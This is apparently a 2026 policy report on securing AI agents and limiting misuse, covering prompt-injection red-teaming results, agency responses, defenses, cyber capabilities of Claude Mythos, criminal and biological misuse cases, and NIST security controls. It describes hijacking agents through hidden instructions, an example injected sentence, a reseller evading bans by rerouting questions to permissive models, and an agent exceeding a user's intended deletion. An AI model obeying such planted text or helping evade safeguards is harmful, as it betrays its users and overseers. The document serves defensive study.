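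Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound for this kind of attack, since participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker usually knows less. But the rates count every attempt, including clumsy first tries. When the researchers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models those attacks had first broken, at least half worked again, so 0.5% badly understates the danger once an attacker has found an attack that works.

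Attacks also carried over between models. The 44 attacks collected against Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* points out that models differed sharply in how easily they were hijacked, and that the more capable ones were not always harder to hijack. A buyer therefore has reason to compare models on security separately from general performance.

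Later results show progress, though their rates are not directly comparable because each test uses different attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported figures that OpenAI published in August 2026 for its GPT-5.6 models. Attacks typed directly into a chat succeeded about 0.05% of the time against the Sol version, while attacks hidden in material that agents read succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time across three versions. In September, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark for hidden instructions.

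Results were less encouraging in the independent benchmark *INFUSE* (October 2026), where 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average. The rate was 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% for the small GPT-5-Nano. A small model may score well partly because it cannot finish the attacker's task.

An agent can also score very well in a test and still be vulnerable to an attack designed for it. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes how Anthropic commissioned a test of an automatic safety check in its coding agent, Claude Code. An outside firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each and recorded an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack for Claude Code that succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample. After 6,000 attack attempts failed in a separate public challenge, the programmer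 Simon Willison (2026) thought that training had made attacks much harder, but he still advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

It is much less clear how often criminals hijack agents outside tests. In its March filing, Anthropic said its list of threats came from research rather than observed incidents, and that most attackers could still earn more from phishing or ransomware. By August, criminals were developing tools to target agents, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026).

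Gray Swan had held five more rounds of its competition by August 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, Gray Swan has also organized a three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on commercial agent software. That contest should give a better idea of the risk to customers than tests with simulated inboxes.

### CAISI's request for information

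On January 8, 2026, CAISI asked the public for advice on securing agents. The request, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), imposes no duties. It covers agents that can make lasting changes outside their own software, but not ordinary chatbots or the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI was interested in three sources of risk: attacks through training data or the material an agent reads, planted backdoors, and models that pursue the wrong goal even though nobody has tampered with them.

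CAISI grouped its questions under five headings:

- which threats are specific to agents, and how they are changing;
- which protections work, and how mature they are;
- how to assess a particular agent and detect incidents;
- how to restrict and monitor an agent's surroundings, and whether its actions can be undone;
- what research and government help the field needs.

The replies were due on March 9. NIST (2026) said that they would inform voluntary guidelines and CAISI's own evaluations.

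*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026), a survey for the Technology Policy Institute, counted more than 80 substantive replies to the request for information. The most common proposal, from Amazon and Microsoft among others, was that NIST extend its existing security frameworks instead of creating a new one. Respondents generally ranked hidden instructions as the top threat. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued that a model's own resistance is not enough, and that ordinary software outside the model should enforce at least some limits. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which CAISI's staff published in May, found wide agreement that security concerns were holding back the adoption of agents.

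Respondents disagreed about whether the government should require anything. Trade associations wanted voluntary guidance, and Anthropic warned that prescriptive rules could lock in particular designs before anyone knows which work best. FDD wanted federal procurement rules to make updated NIST standards mandatory for agents. It also urged NIST to finish its overlays for agents, since agencies were already using agents. Wallsten and Oh Lam doubt that voluntary guidance would stay voluntary in practice, because courts could treat a NIST standard as the measure of reasonable care, and insurers and procurement officials could adopt it. That seems plausible for a detailed standard, but less so for advice so general that a company could claim to have followed it no matter what it did.

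Digital identity was also contested. Companies such as Okta and GoDaddy want each agent to carry credentials that others can verify, so that a service can tell which agent is acting and cut off its access quickly. Several proposed basing these credentials on their own technology. Wallsten and Oh Lam warn that the company whose design became the standard would gain a lasting advantage and other firms would have to build around it.

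Some respondents wanted NIST to consider risks other than outside attackers. Anthropic gave the example of a user who tells an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user might mean only that person's emails from last month, but the agent could delete all the emails in both groups. Anthropic and Microsoft said that the federal definition of a security incident does not fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI, recommended more work on detecting scheming.

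In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* set out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test capable agents. The agencies defined incidents as significant actions by agents that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" had directed, so the definition excludes hijacking.

### Defenses and their costs

Developers can train a model to resist hidden instructions without changing how people use the agent. OpenAI built *GPT-Red* (2026), an automated attacker, to produce attacks for this training. It can edit only part of what the target model reads. The training rewards the attacker when an injection succeeds and the target when it resists. Anthropic adds classifiers, separate programs that check the model's inputs, outputs and internal activity for signs of an attack. Results from 2026 suggest that such measures make attacks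 much rarer but do not rule them out.

Other defenses limit the damage after a model has followed the wrong instructions, but they usually make the agent less useful. According to UK AISI's *AgentDojo* page, the benchmark measures both how well agents do their ordinary work and how well they resist attacks, so evaluators can measure this loss of usefulness. Few such measurements have been published so far.

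**Least privilege** means giving an agent only the access its task requires. An agent that pays bills might be allowed to pay only known suppliers. In the email example, an agent with read-only access could not have marked the deadline message as read, but its user would also have lost automatic sorting. Such limits reduce usefulness most for general assistants, because their users want them to handle tasks that nobody planned for. Anthropic also notes that the technical standards for connecting agents to other services support such fine limits unevenly.

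**Separating trusted from untrusted text** can involve splitting an agent into two models. The first receives only the user's request and plans the steps. The second, which has no tools, reads outside material and returns a limited answer, such as a date, so an email cannot add a step to the plan. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that isolate untrusted material in this way. However, the agent can no longer freely change its plan based on what it reads, and that flexibility is much of the reason for using an agent to research a question or fix a program. The second model could also still leave the contract deadline out of its answer, and if it can return free text, the first model may treat that text as more reliable than the original email.

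**Human approval** requires a person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and Anthropic warns that people get used to clicking "yes". Checking every step might also take as much effort as doing the work themselves. Developers can ask for approval of a short plan at the start, or only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database. But it is hard to specify in advance which actions matter. In the example, marking an email as read could lead to the user losing a contract, yet few people would want to confirm such a seemingly trivial action each time.

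**Isolation** confines an agent to a closed environment, or sandbox, with limited access to files and the network. Restricting outgoing connections is especially useful against data theft, because an attacker needs a way to send the data out. In its reply to CAISI, the coding-agent company Cognition AI argued for virtual machines over containers, which are a lighter form of isolation. Containers share the core of the host computer's operating system, so a flaw in that core could let an agent escape. Each virtual machine runs its own operating system, but generally needs more computing resources.

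Isolation works well for coding agents, which can do much of their work on a copy of the files. It helps less with an agent that shops, books travel or answers mail, because the agent needs access to the accounts where it could do harm. A sandbox would not have helped the user who missed the deadline, because the hijacked agent acted only within the mailbox it was supposed to manage.

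## Harmful uses of AI that federal policy targets

In misuse the user is the attacker, unlike in agent hijacking, where the user is usually the victim. Federal policy mainly targets four kinds of misuse: breaking into computers; making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; fraud and impersonation; and covert influence campaigns. All four are older than language models, so the risk a model adds depends largely on how much it helps attackers do beyond what they already could.

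### Uplift

Uplift is how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success above what it would be with existing tools. If an attacker succeeds with probability p₀ using search engines, textbooks and ordinary hacking software, and with probability p₁ when also using a model, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. A model that only repeats what a textbook explains has an uplift near zero, even if its answers look alarming. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for developers, uses a similar baseline and calls the added danger "marginal risk".

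If everyone makes one attempt, the expected extra harm is:

> number of attackers × (p₁ − p₀) × damage per success

A small uplift for many people can therefore do more harm than a large one for a few, as in this invented example:

| | Low-skilled attackers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success without the model | 1% | 40% |
| Chance of success with the model | 3% | 80% |
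| Extra successes | 200 | 4 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Extra damage | $20 million | $4 million |

The experts' success rate rises by 40 percentage points and the low-skilled attackers' by only two, yet the low-skilled attackers cause five times as much extra damage. The experts would cause more extra damage if each of their successes did more than $5 million in damage, as an attack on a power grid or the release of a contagious virus easily could.

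Real uplift is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same attackers would have achieved without the model. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, defines uplift more broadly to include the speed, scale and depth of an attack. A criminal who can attack ten targets in the time one used to take may do ten times the damage, even if each attack is no more likely to succeed.

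### Computer intrusion and the Mythos announcement

A model can help an intruder find a flaw in a program, write an exploit (code that uses the flaw to break in), move through the victim's network and sort the stolen data. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at the first two tasks that the company did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before similar models became widely available.

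Anthropic had by then used Claude Mythos Preview to find thousands of zero-days (flaws unknown to a program's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method. The researchers put a program and its source code in a closed environment, asked the model to find a vulnerability, and left it to read the code and run experiments. They gave each copy of the model a different file to keep the copies from all finding the same bug. Another copy then checked whether each reported bug was real and important.

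One of the flaws had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When two computers exchange data, the receiver reports which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. An attacker could supply a start about two billion places away from the real range, which made the arithmetic overflow. OpenBSD then treated one number as both below a lower limit and above a higher one. It deleted the only gap on its list, tried to attach a new gap to the deleted entry, and crashed. Anyone who could connect to the machine could crash it remotely. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

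The larger change was in writing exploits. Carlini and colleagues had earlier given Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's strongest public model, a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181. In a test on about 7,000 entry points to open-source programs, Opus 4.6 caused one crash at the third of five severity levels and none above it. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, full control of what the program does next, on ten fully patched targets. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning.

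The Firefox exploits used flaws that Mozilla, which makes the browser, had already fixed in the next version, and they worked against the JavaScript engine on its own, without the browser's other defenses. The figure therefore does not mean that the model found 181 ways into an up-to-date browser. The comparison with Opus 4.6 is still striking, and Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the model's ability to assemble complete attacks had concerned them most in internal testing.

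Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing its models as powerful, but outside results also suggest that they are. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws*, Mythos identified 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, whereas an earlier scan with Opus 4.6 had led Mozilla to fix 22 security-sensitive bugs.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test of the model on a simulated company network. Taking over the network required 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all the steps, and did so in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. But the network had no human defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether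 it would succeed against a well-defended system. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed the same simulation in six of ten attempts in May. It also completed a second simulation, which the April version had failed, in three of ten attempts.

Carlini and colleagues expect such models to favor defenders in the long run, because developers will be able to find bugs before they ship new code. They are less confident about the transition. When they wrote, developers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws the model had found. A patch also helps only those who install it. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a published patch helps attackers find the bug and exploit it against anyone who has not yet updated. If models shorten the time from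 patch to exploit, organizations that update slowly will be worse off even as the software improves.

### Intrusions with less capable models

Criminals and spies did not need Mythos. None of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report involved a Mythos-class model, and some were extensive all the same:

- A Russian espionage group, which Anthropic linked to the hackers known as Midnight Blizzard, used AI agents to check whether security products had detected its malware. If they had, the agents rewrote the malware until it passed. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.
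- A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work.
- Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, ran a program that searched the software of network devices for flaws around the clock. One of its workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.
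- A single French-speaking activist broke into the systems of European political groups and copied about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

Anthropic concluded that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The activist's campaign is good evidence for this, since one person did what would once have taken a team. The case of the Russian group, Midnight Blizzard, is weaker evidence because the group was already highly capable and mainly gained speed. Anthropic also chose these cases because they were notable rather than typical.

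Google found a case that came closer to what Anthropic had warned about in April. On May 11, the company announced in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* that it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit it believed was developed with the help of AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular tool for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it on a mass scale but made mistakes in setting it up, and the tool's developer has since fixed the flaw.

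### How Mythos moved the White House

In April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about Mythos, according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026). Banks had reason to worry because they run a lot of old software and a successful attack on one can quickly affect others. PYMNTS, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the release of Mythos and other powerful models prompted White House talks on checking models before release.

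On May 6, Kevin Hassett, the President's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order that would require developers to prove new models safe before release, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). But the order that officials then drafted was voluntary. Trump was due to sign it on May 21 but called off the ceremony, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

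Trump signed a revised order, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares it with a leaked draft. The main change was to give the government early access to the most cyber-capable models for up to 30 days instead of 90. CSIS concluded that concerns about Mythos had barely changed the administration's overall approach. That is a fair description of the rules for developers, but the order also brought in the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to deal with a kind of risk that the government had previously left largely to CAISI.

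CISA, the Treasury and the NSA each have a different job in responding to intrusions. The White House told CISA to issue binding directives that speed up the defense of civilian federal networks, and to make defensive tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. It told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that finds software flaws, confirms them and decides which to patch first. The NSA decides which AI models the early-access arrangement covers.

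CSIS questioned the choice of the Treasury, since most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), the administration had cut CISA's workforce by a third and proposed to reduce its budget by another $700 million. With fewer staff and possibly less money, CISA will struggle to handle thousands of newly discovered flaws.

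### Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons

The main concern with weapons of mass destruction is the damage a single successful attack could do. A model could explain published research, plan experiments, analyze results or help work out why an experiment failed, but it cannot supply a virus sample, enriched uranium or a laboratory. NIST notes that an attacker usually has to complete a series of tasks, only some of which a model makes easier, and that controls on physical materials may reduce the risk more than anything a model developer does.

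Anthropic's September report contains five biological cases, and the company believes that no private company had published such evidence before. All five involved working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. In May 2026, its filters blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work, at a military research institute, aimed to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a service that gave covert access to Claude to researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate.

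Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the stronger models limited the researcher to two weak ones, which Anthropic judged gave mostly clerical help. A third user had Opus 5, a much stronger model, draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application concerned viruses related to smallpox, and the filters allowed it because its stated aim was to weaken the virus.

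The third case shows how hard it is to rely on filters. The same experiment can reveal how to weaken a virus or how to keep it dangerous, and the text of a request may not show which the researcher wants. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users. It was confident that its 2025 models were too weak to give meaningful help with dangerous research, but it can no longer say the same of its current models.

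The report has no nuclear category. It has more evidence on conventional weapons. In one case, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success.

CAISI leads the government's testing of models for these dangers. The Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, holds much of the secret knowledge needed to test models realistically for nuclear risks. Other protections have little to do with AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that a laboratory does not unknowingly make part of a dangerous virus.

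### Fraud and impersonation

Fraud is closer to the case in which AI helps many attackers a little. Models write fluent messages in any language, imitate voices and faces, and keep up conversations with many victims at once. They also automate less visible work. One Russian-speaking group in Anthropic's report used bots to open accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and paid services to get past the tests meant to keep bots out. It also sent victims to a copy of a company's identity-check page. The page passed everything on to the real company, so victims completed a genuine check while the group captured their documents and the verified session.

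Another group sold cheap access to a model it falsely claimed was Claude. Its software stole customers' Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers. Stolen access is valuable to criminals because the victim pays for the computing and the activity appears under the victim's name.

The Justice Department prosecutes fraud, and the FTC can act against businesses that deceive consumers and against people who pose as companies or government agencies. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in 2024 that the restrictions on robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. The agencies don't have to prove that a model made the fraud more effective, so these powers are easier to use than rules based on a model's capabilities.

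### Covert influence campaigns

With an AI model, a few people can produce what used to require a newsroom. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to a French advertising agency that used Claude to write or rewrite at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. The agency slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences, apparently depending on who was paying. More than 250 fake accounts commented on the articles, but few real people seem to have read them.

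Most of the campaigns in the report failed in the same way, except those that already had an audience. A Russian operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to prepare daily material for a radio station, and staff and contractors of Russian state media used it to write for their own outlets. This suggests that AI has made propaganda much cheaper to produce without making it much easier to get people's attention. However, Anthropic sees only how the messages are produced and cannot measure whether they changed anyone's mind.

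The federal response is weakest here. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and in April the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. The administration argued that such work had led to censorship of Americans. Prosecutors can still bring cases over hacking, fraud or undisclosed work for a foreign government, but companies and private researchers now do much of the detection. Anthropic found the radio operation after a tip from a private research group, All Eyes on Wagner.

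### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

The most detailed federal advice to developers on all this is NIST's draft, known as AI 800-1. It is voluntary and sets out seven objectives:

1. Forecast what a planned model will be able to do, using evidence from similar models, and list who might misuse it and how.
2. Decide in advance which safeguards each dangerous capability would require.
3. Protect the weights from theft. If a model is safe only while its weights stay secret, pause development when the risk of theft becomes too high.
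4. Measure the model's dangerous capabilities, and have a well-resourced team try to defeat the safeguards.
5. Add safeguards, and delay or limit the release if the remaining risk is too great.
6. Monitor use of the model after release and respond to misuse.
7. Publish how the company manages these risks.

NIST lets each developer decide how much risk to tolerate and sets no numerical thresholds, so two companies could follow the guidance faithfully and reach opposite decisions about the same model. NIST recommends a margin of safety because attackers keep learning after a release and may have more time than the testers had.

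Mythos shows how difficult the forecasting is. The obvious model for comparison was Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described a month before the Mythos announcement as far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6's success rate at developing exploits unaided was close to zero. Carlini and colleagues say they did not train Mythos Preview specifically for this skill, which came with general improvements in coding and reasoning. A developer relying on a forecast based on Opus 4.6 would have badly underestimated Mythos. NIST advises testing more often during training when a forecast is uncertain, which is probably more useful than the forecast itself.

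The guidance appears to have stalled. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* announced the second draft on January 15, 2025, five days before Trump rescinded the Biden order it is partly based on. Comments closed on March 15. The latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* is also dated March 15 and lists NIST as processing the comments. NIST has since published AI 800-3, on evaluating models, and AI 800-4, on monitoring them after release, but there is no sign of a final AI 800-1.

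### Prosecuting the people who misuse AI

In section 4 of Executive Order 14409, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize three existing criminal laws:

| Law | What it mainly covers |
|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 1028 | Fraud involving identity documents and personal identifying information |
| 18 U.S.C. 1030, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Accessing or damaging computers without authorization |
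| 18 U.S.C. 1343 | Fraud by means of electronic communications, known as wire fraud |

Section 4 does not create any new crime or raise any penalty, which only Congress could do. It is also narrower than the list of laws suggests, because the White House directed it at people who use AI to break into computers, or who use AI during a break-in to further another crime. A criminal who clones a grandson's voice to ask his grandmother for money has committed wire fraud, and prosecutors can still bring the case, but it falls outside the priority because it involves no hacking.

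The order expressly covers people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. That should make it harder for a defendant to argue that the agent, not its user, carried out the intrusion.

There is a reasonable case for punishing users rather than restricting models. The same model can help a hospital find a security flaw and a criminal exploit it, so the difference is the user's intent. Restrictions also affect every honest user, whereas a prosecution affects only the accused. In the order, Trump credited America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to burden developers with regulation.

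The case for relying on prosecution is weaker when attackers are abroad. American prosecutors can charge Russian intelligence officers or students in China but will rarely get them into a courtroom. Stolen logins make offenders harder to identify. Prosecution also comes after the harm, which may be acceptable for a stolen credit card but not for an epidemic. The Brennan Center argued that even the order's testing and sharing of threat information would not be enough to prevent a cyber catastrophe, and called on Congress to set binding standards.

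Safeguards also have gaps. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya request, the service's operator returned within days and then changed the software to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. Prosecution and safeguards therefore work better together than alone. Prosecution is most useful against fraud and ordinary hacking, where offenders strike repeatedly and prosecutors can reach some of them, but it offers little protection against a single attack with a biological weapon.

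### Models with published weights

Most safeguards depend on the developer running the model. A company can filter requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts on its own service, but it can't do so when someone runs a downloaded copy. NIST warns that once weights are widely available, the options for withdrawing a model or preventing further changes to it are "severely limited."

Attackers already combine models hosted by AI companies with models running on internal networks. A researcher whom Anthropic linked to Chinese military institutions used Claude to write software for choosing air-defense targets, and changed the software's default scenario to sites in Taiwan. The researcher also connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic ended the account's access to Claude by banning it, but could not switch off the other model.

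NIST suggests several precautions for developers who want to publish a model's weights. They can remove dangerous material, such as certain biological data, before training, and try training methods that make safeguards harder to remove. They can also offer the model through their own service for a while to see how people misuse it before releasing the weights. NIST cautions that these measures vary widely in effectiveness.

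NIST also wants developers to judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of existing models. If an equally capable model is already free to download, another one adds little danger. This is a sensible way to judge a single release, but over a series of releases, each model may pass the test because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last, while the total danger keeps growing.

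Published weights benefit security because a hospital or a small software project can run the model without sending confidential code to an outside company, and independent researchers can study it closely. Publishing weights also limits how long a company can keep a dangerous capability to itself. Anthropic said in April that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread to developers less committed to safety. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Holding back a model mainly gives defenders time to patch their systems before someone publishes the weights of a comparable one.

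## Security controls for AI that agencies run

The government does not need a company's consent to require protection for the AI systems that federal agencies run. An existing information security law covers every computer system an agency uses, including AI systems. But most of the detailed rules under that law predate language models, and NIST has not finished adapting them.

A hypothetical benefits agency can show how the rules work. It gives its 2,000 caseworkers an assistant built on a commercial language model, which a vendor hosts in its cloud. The assistant reads a caseworker's incoming email, finds the matching case file, summarizes both and drafts a reply. It can also change the status of a case, for example from "waiting for documents" to "ready for decision." Anyone can add text to the model's input by emailing the agency, and the case files contain medical records, bank details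 and home addresses.

### From statute to authorization

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information in proportion to the harm a breach could cause. Congress left the details to the executive branch. Most of NIST's publications are advice, but agencies must follow its Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS), two of which set out a procedure for meeting this duty.

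Under FIPS 199, an agency estimates the harm from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads information they should not), integrity (someone wrongly changes it) or availability (people cannot get it when they need it). The rating is low for limited harm, moderate for serious harm and high for severe or catastrophic harm. The highest of the three ratings then applies to the whole system. For the assistant, the result might be:

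> highest of (confidentiality: moderate, integrity: moderate, availability: low) = moderate

A leak of medical records would seriously harm the people in them, and a false case status could delay a disabled person's payments for weeks. If the assistant stopped working, caseworkers could go back to reading their own email, so availability gets only a low rating. The agency might rate confidentiality high if the files included the addresses of people hiding from violent former partners.

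This rating measures how bad a breach would be, not how likely it is, so an assistant that follows one hidden instruction in ten gets the same rating as one that resists nearly all of them. The agency is supposed to consider likelihood later, when it assesses the system's risks.

NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lists more than a thousand security controls and enhancements, which are stricter or more specific additions to a control. A companion volume, SP 800-53B, sorts many of them into low, moderate and high baselines, and FIPS 200 requires agencies to start from the baseline that matches their rating. They can then tailor it by dropping controls that do not apply, adding others, and filling in details that NIST left open, such as how often to scan for flaws.

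Engineers put the security controls in place and assessors check them. A senior official, the authorizing official, then reads the results and decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. If so, the official signs an authorization to operate. The agency keeps monitoring the system, and the official can withdraw the authorization or demand a new assessment after a major change. Since nobody can prove that a language model will resist every attack, the decision to accept the remaining risk matters more for an AI assistant than for a system such as a payroll database.

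### NIST's overlays for AI

An overlay adapts the controls to one kind of system, so that each agency does not have to work out for itself what "least privilege" means for an AI agent. NIST began its AI overlay project in 2025. In October 2026 it renamed the project to comply with Trump's order on terminology, and the current page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five proposed use cases:

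- adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model;
- using and fine-tuning predictive AI;
- using a single AI agent;
- using several agents that work together;
- security controls for AI developers.

The benefits assistant falls under the first of these, and also under the third because it can change case records.

The most detailed material so far is a discussion draft on predictive AI that NIST (2026) issued in January. It covers two workflows. In one, a model predicts when equipment will fail and orders maintenance. In the other, a model screens job applicants' resumes, and the employer updates the model with the results of interviews and hires. The resume workflow is more like the benefits assistant because, in both, strangers write the text that the model reads.

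NIST starts from the attacks in its own taxonomy and matches each one to controls that could prevent or limit it. It then identifies the controls that an organization should already have, assuming that the system is rated moderate and the moderate baseline is in place. Finally, it tailors the selected controls to the use case. NIST asked reviewers whether its assumption about the rating and baseline was sound and said it would revisit it. An agency with a poorly run baseline would be adding AI protections to a system that an ordinary intruder could already enter.

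NIST worked out 11 controls as samples and listed 48 more for possible inclusion. The longer list ranges from filtering a model's output to regulating the voltage of its power supply. An agency that implemented only the moderate baseline would miss six of the 11 samples.

The changes NIST proposed are also modest. It added explanatory discussion to all 11 controls and, in one case, suggested when to carry out scans, but it did not change any of the requirements. In SP 800-53, the discussion explains a control without adding duties, so an agency could meet every requirement and ignore most of the new advice about AI. NIST described the samples as illustrations, and the drafts may be stricter.

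In January, NIST planned to release drafts of an introductory volume and the predictive AI overlay for comment by the third quarter of the fiscal year, which ended in June 2026. Both drafts are late. When NIST last updated the project page on October 20, the January outline was still the newest overlay text on it. The overlays for generative AI, developers and agents are planned to follow in that order. NIST hoped to finish all of them in 2027, "pending available resources."

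NIST has put the simplest systems first and agents last, although a successful attack on an agent can do the most damage. The order has some logic because attacks on predictive models are older and researchers understand them better. But an agency that wants to deploy the benefits assistant in December 2026 has no overlay for it, not even a draft. The finished overlays will not automatically bind agencies. NIST plans to publish them as guidance, in interagency reports, and expects organizations to apply the controls as they need them.

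### Six controls on the benefits assistant

Without an overlay, the agency has to interpret SP 800-53 itself, with some help from the outline for predictive AI. Each control has a code that begins with an abbreviation of its family's name. In these codes, "SI" stands for System and Information Integrity, not Trump's new name for AI.

**Least privilege (AC-6).** NIST extends this control in its outline from people and ordinary programs to models and AI agents, and suggests giving each automated service its own identity instead of a shared account. The benefits assistant should therefore work with the permissions of the caseworker it is helping. If each caseworker handles 80 cases, someone who hijacks the assistant through one caseworker's inbox can reach at most 80 files. If the assistant used a shared account with access to every file, the same attack could expose all 160,000.

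An attacker could still hijack the assistant within those 80 files. A claimant could hide instructions in an email that make the assistant copy another claimant's bank details into its reply. The assistant could do this using only the permissions it is supposed to have.

**Input checking (SI-10).** In ordinary software, this control means checking that a date field contains a date or that a number is within a sensible range. For the assistant, the agency could accept only certain types of attachment, strip out invisible text and filter for hidden instructions. One enhancement on NIST's longer list restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. A benefits agency can enforce approved formats, but it can't limit inputs to trusted sources because it cannot refuse email from the public.

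Another of the sample controls, SI-3(8), deals with unauthorized commands. NIST suggests detecting commands in a model's input in much the same way as SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form. That works for commands aimed at the software around the model. Although the control seems designed to stop prompt injection, it is much less useful for protecting the model itself, because a hidden instruction can be a polite English sentence such as "Please attach the full file for reference."

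**Logging (AU-2 and AU-6).** The agency decides which events to record and reviews the logs. NIST has listed both controls for the overlay but has not yet written AI guidance for them. Beyond logins, an investigator would need the log to show what the caseworker asked, which emails and files the model read, which version of the model was running, what it wrote and which records it changed.

A related control, SI-4(2), calls for automated monitoring in real time. NIST wants these tools to flag attempts at poisoning or evasion, and unusual activity that suggests someone is extracting information about the model. But a hijacked assistant may do nothing unusual. Caseworkers change case statuses all day, so one more change will hardly stand out. A full log also creates a second copy of the medical records, which the agency must protect as carefully as the first.

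**Supply chain (SR-4 and SR-11).** These controls cover where components come from and whether they are authentic. For the assistant, the components include the model, the vendor's software, open-source libraries and any add-ons. A digital signature can confirm that a model file is the one the vendor released, but not that the training data was clean, so a model with a backdoor can still have a valid signature.

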